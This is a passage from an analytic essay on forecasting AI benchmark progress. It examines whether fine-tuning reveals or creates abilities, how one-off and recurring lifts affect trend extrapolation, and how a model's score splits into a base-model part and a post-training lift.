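Premise 3 is mostly about which tests people choose. Researchers like tests with clear answers that a computer can mark, and fine-tuning also works best on those tasks. Models may improve more slowly on tasks without such answers. This bias exists whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates one.

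Whether fine-tuning reveals or creates an ability matters most for premise 4. If a little fine-tuning reveals an ability that pretraining had already built, the base model may have many other latent abilities that need equally little work, which would be a good reason to expect progress to spread quickly. If fine-tuning creates the ability from a large set of specialised examples, someone may have to collect new examples for each new kind of work.

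Premises 1 and 4 can therefore conflict. If fine-tuning only revealed an ability that the model at the low end of a range already had, the low date moves earlier, the crossing takes longer, and progress on that test looks slower. But that conclusion also makes it more likely that models have latent abilities on other tasks. People who cite a very short crossing as evidence of fast general progress often have to treat the ability as new when they calculate the speed and as latent when they extend it to other tasks.

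The single factor that Zhang and colleagues found gives premise 4 some support. After the same amount of practice, models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. But this finding is about differences between models, and the human range could still be narrow on one test and wide on another. A steady increase in the common factor could then take months to cross the human range on the first test and decades on the second.

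### One-off gains and recurring gains

Even if fine-tuning reveals an ability, it isn't obvious whether the gain should count towards the speed of progress. Some people would leave it out because developers can only discover once that a model does better when it follows instructions, reasons step by step or knows the format of a test. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and a new technique adds 20 points once. Scores then rise by 40 points over two years, and anyone who extends that trend will expect 20 points a year when the rate has gone back to 10.

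There is good evidence that some gains run out in this way. The fine-tuning that greatly improved older models on MMLU and GSM8K did little for newer ones. Training on MATH's own problems raised the score of a small PaLM model but not that of the corresponding Minerva model, which had already been trained on mathematics. The estimated compute-equivalent gain from step-by-step reasoning was also smaller for newer models.

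Others would leave the gains in the trend because such gains keep coming. Each larger base model may have new latent abilities, and researchers keep finding ways to bring them out. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, whereas a model learning a format has nothing more to gain once it has learned it. Users also benefit whether or not the ability was latent, so a forecast of what AI will do in the world has to include these gains.

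It helps to separate a lift that recurs from a lift that grows. Write the score at time t as

S(t) = B(t) + E(t),

where B is what the base model would score and E is the lift from everything done afterwards. If every new model gets the same 20-point lift, E is constant. The gain recurs with each model, but scores rise at the same rate as they would have without it. Only a growing E makes measured progress faster than the progress of base models. The crossing time gets shorter if E is larger at the high end than at the low end, and longer if it is smaller.

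The lift from learning a test's format seems to rise quickly and then stay flat or shrink as newer base models can already handle the format, so extending the early rise into the future would be a mistake. The lift from reinforcement learning was still growing when OpenAI released o1, so leaving it out would have made forecasts of usable ability too low. But part of that growth came from developers moving more of their compute into reinforcement learning. They can raise its share of total training compute from 1% to 50% only once, and after that, reinforcement learning compute can outgrow the total by at most a factor of two.
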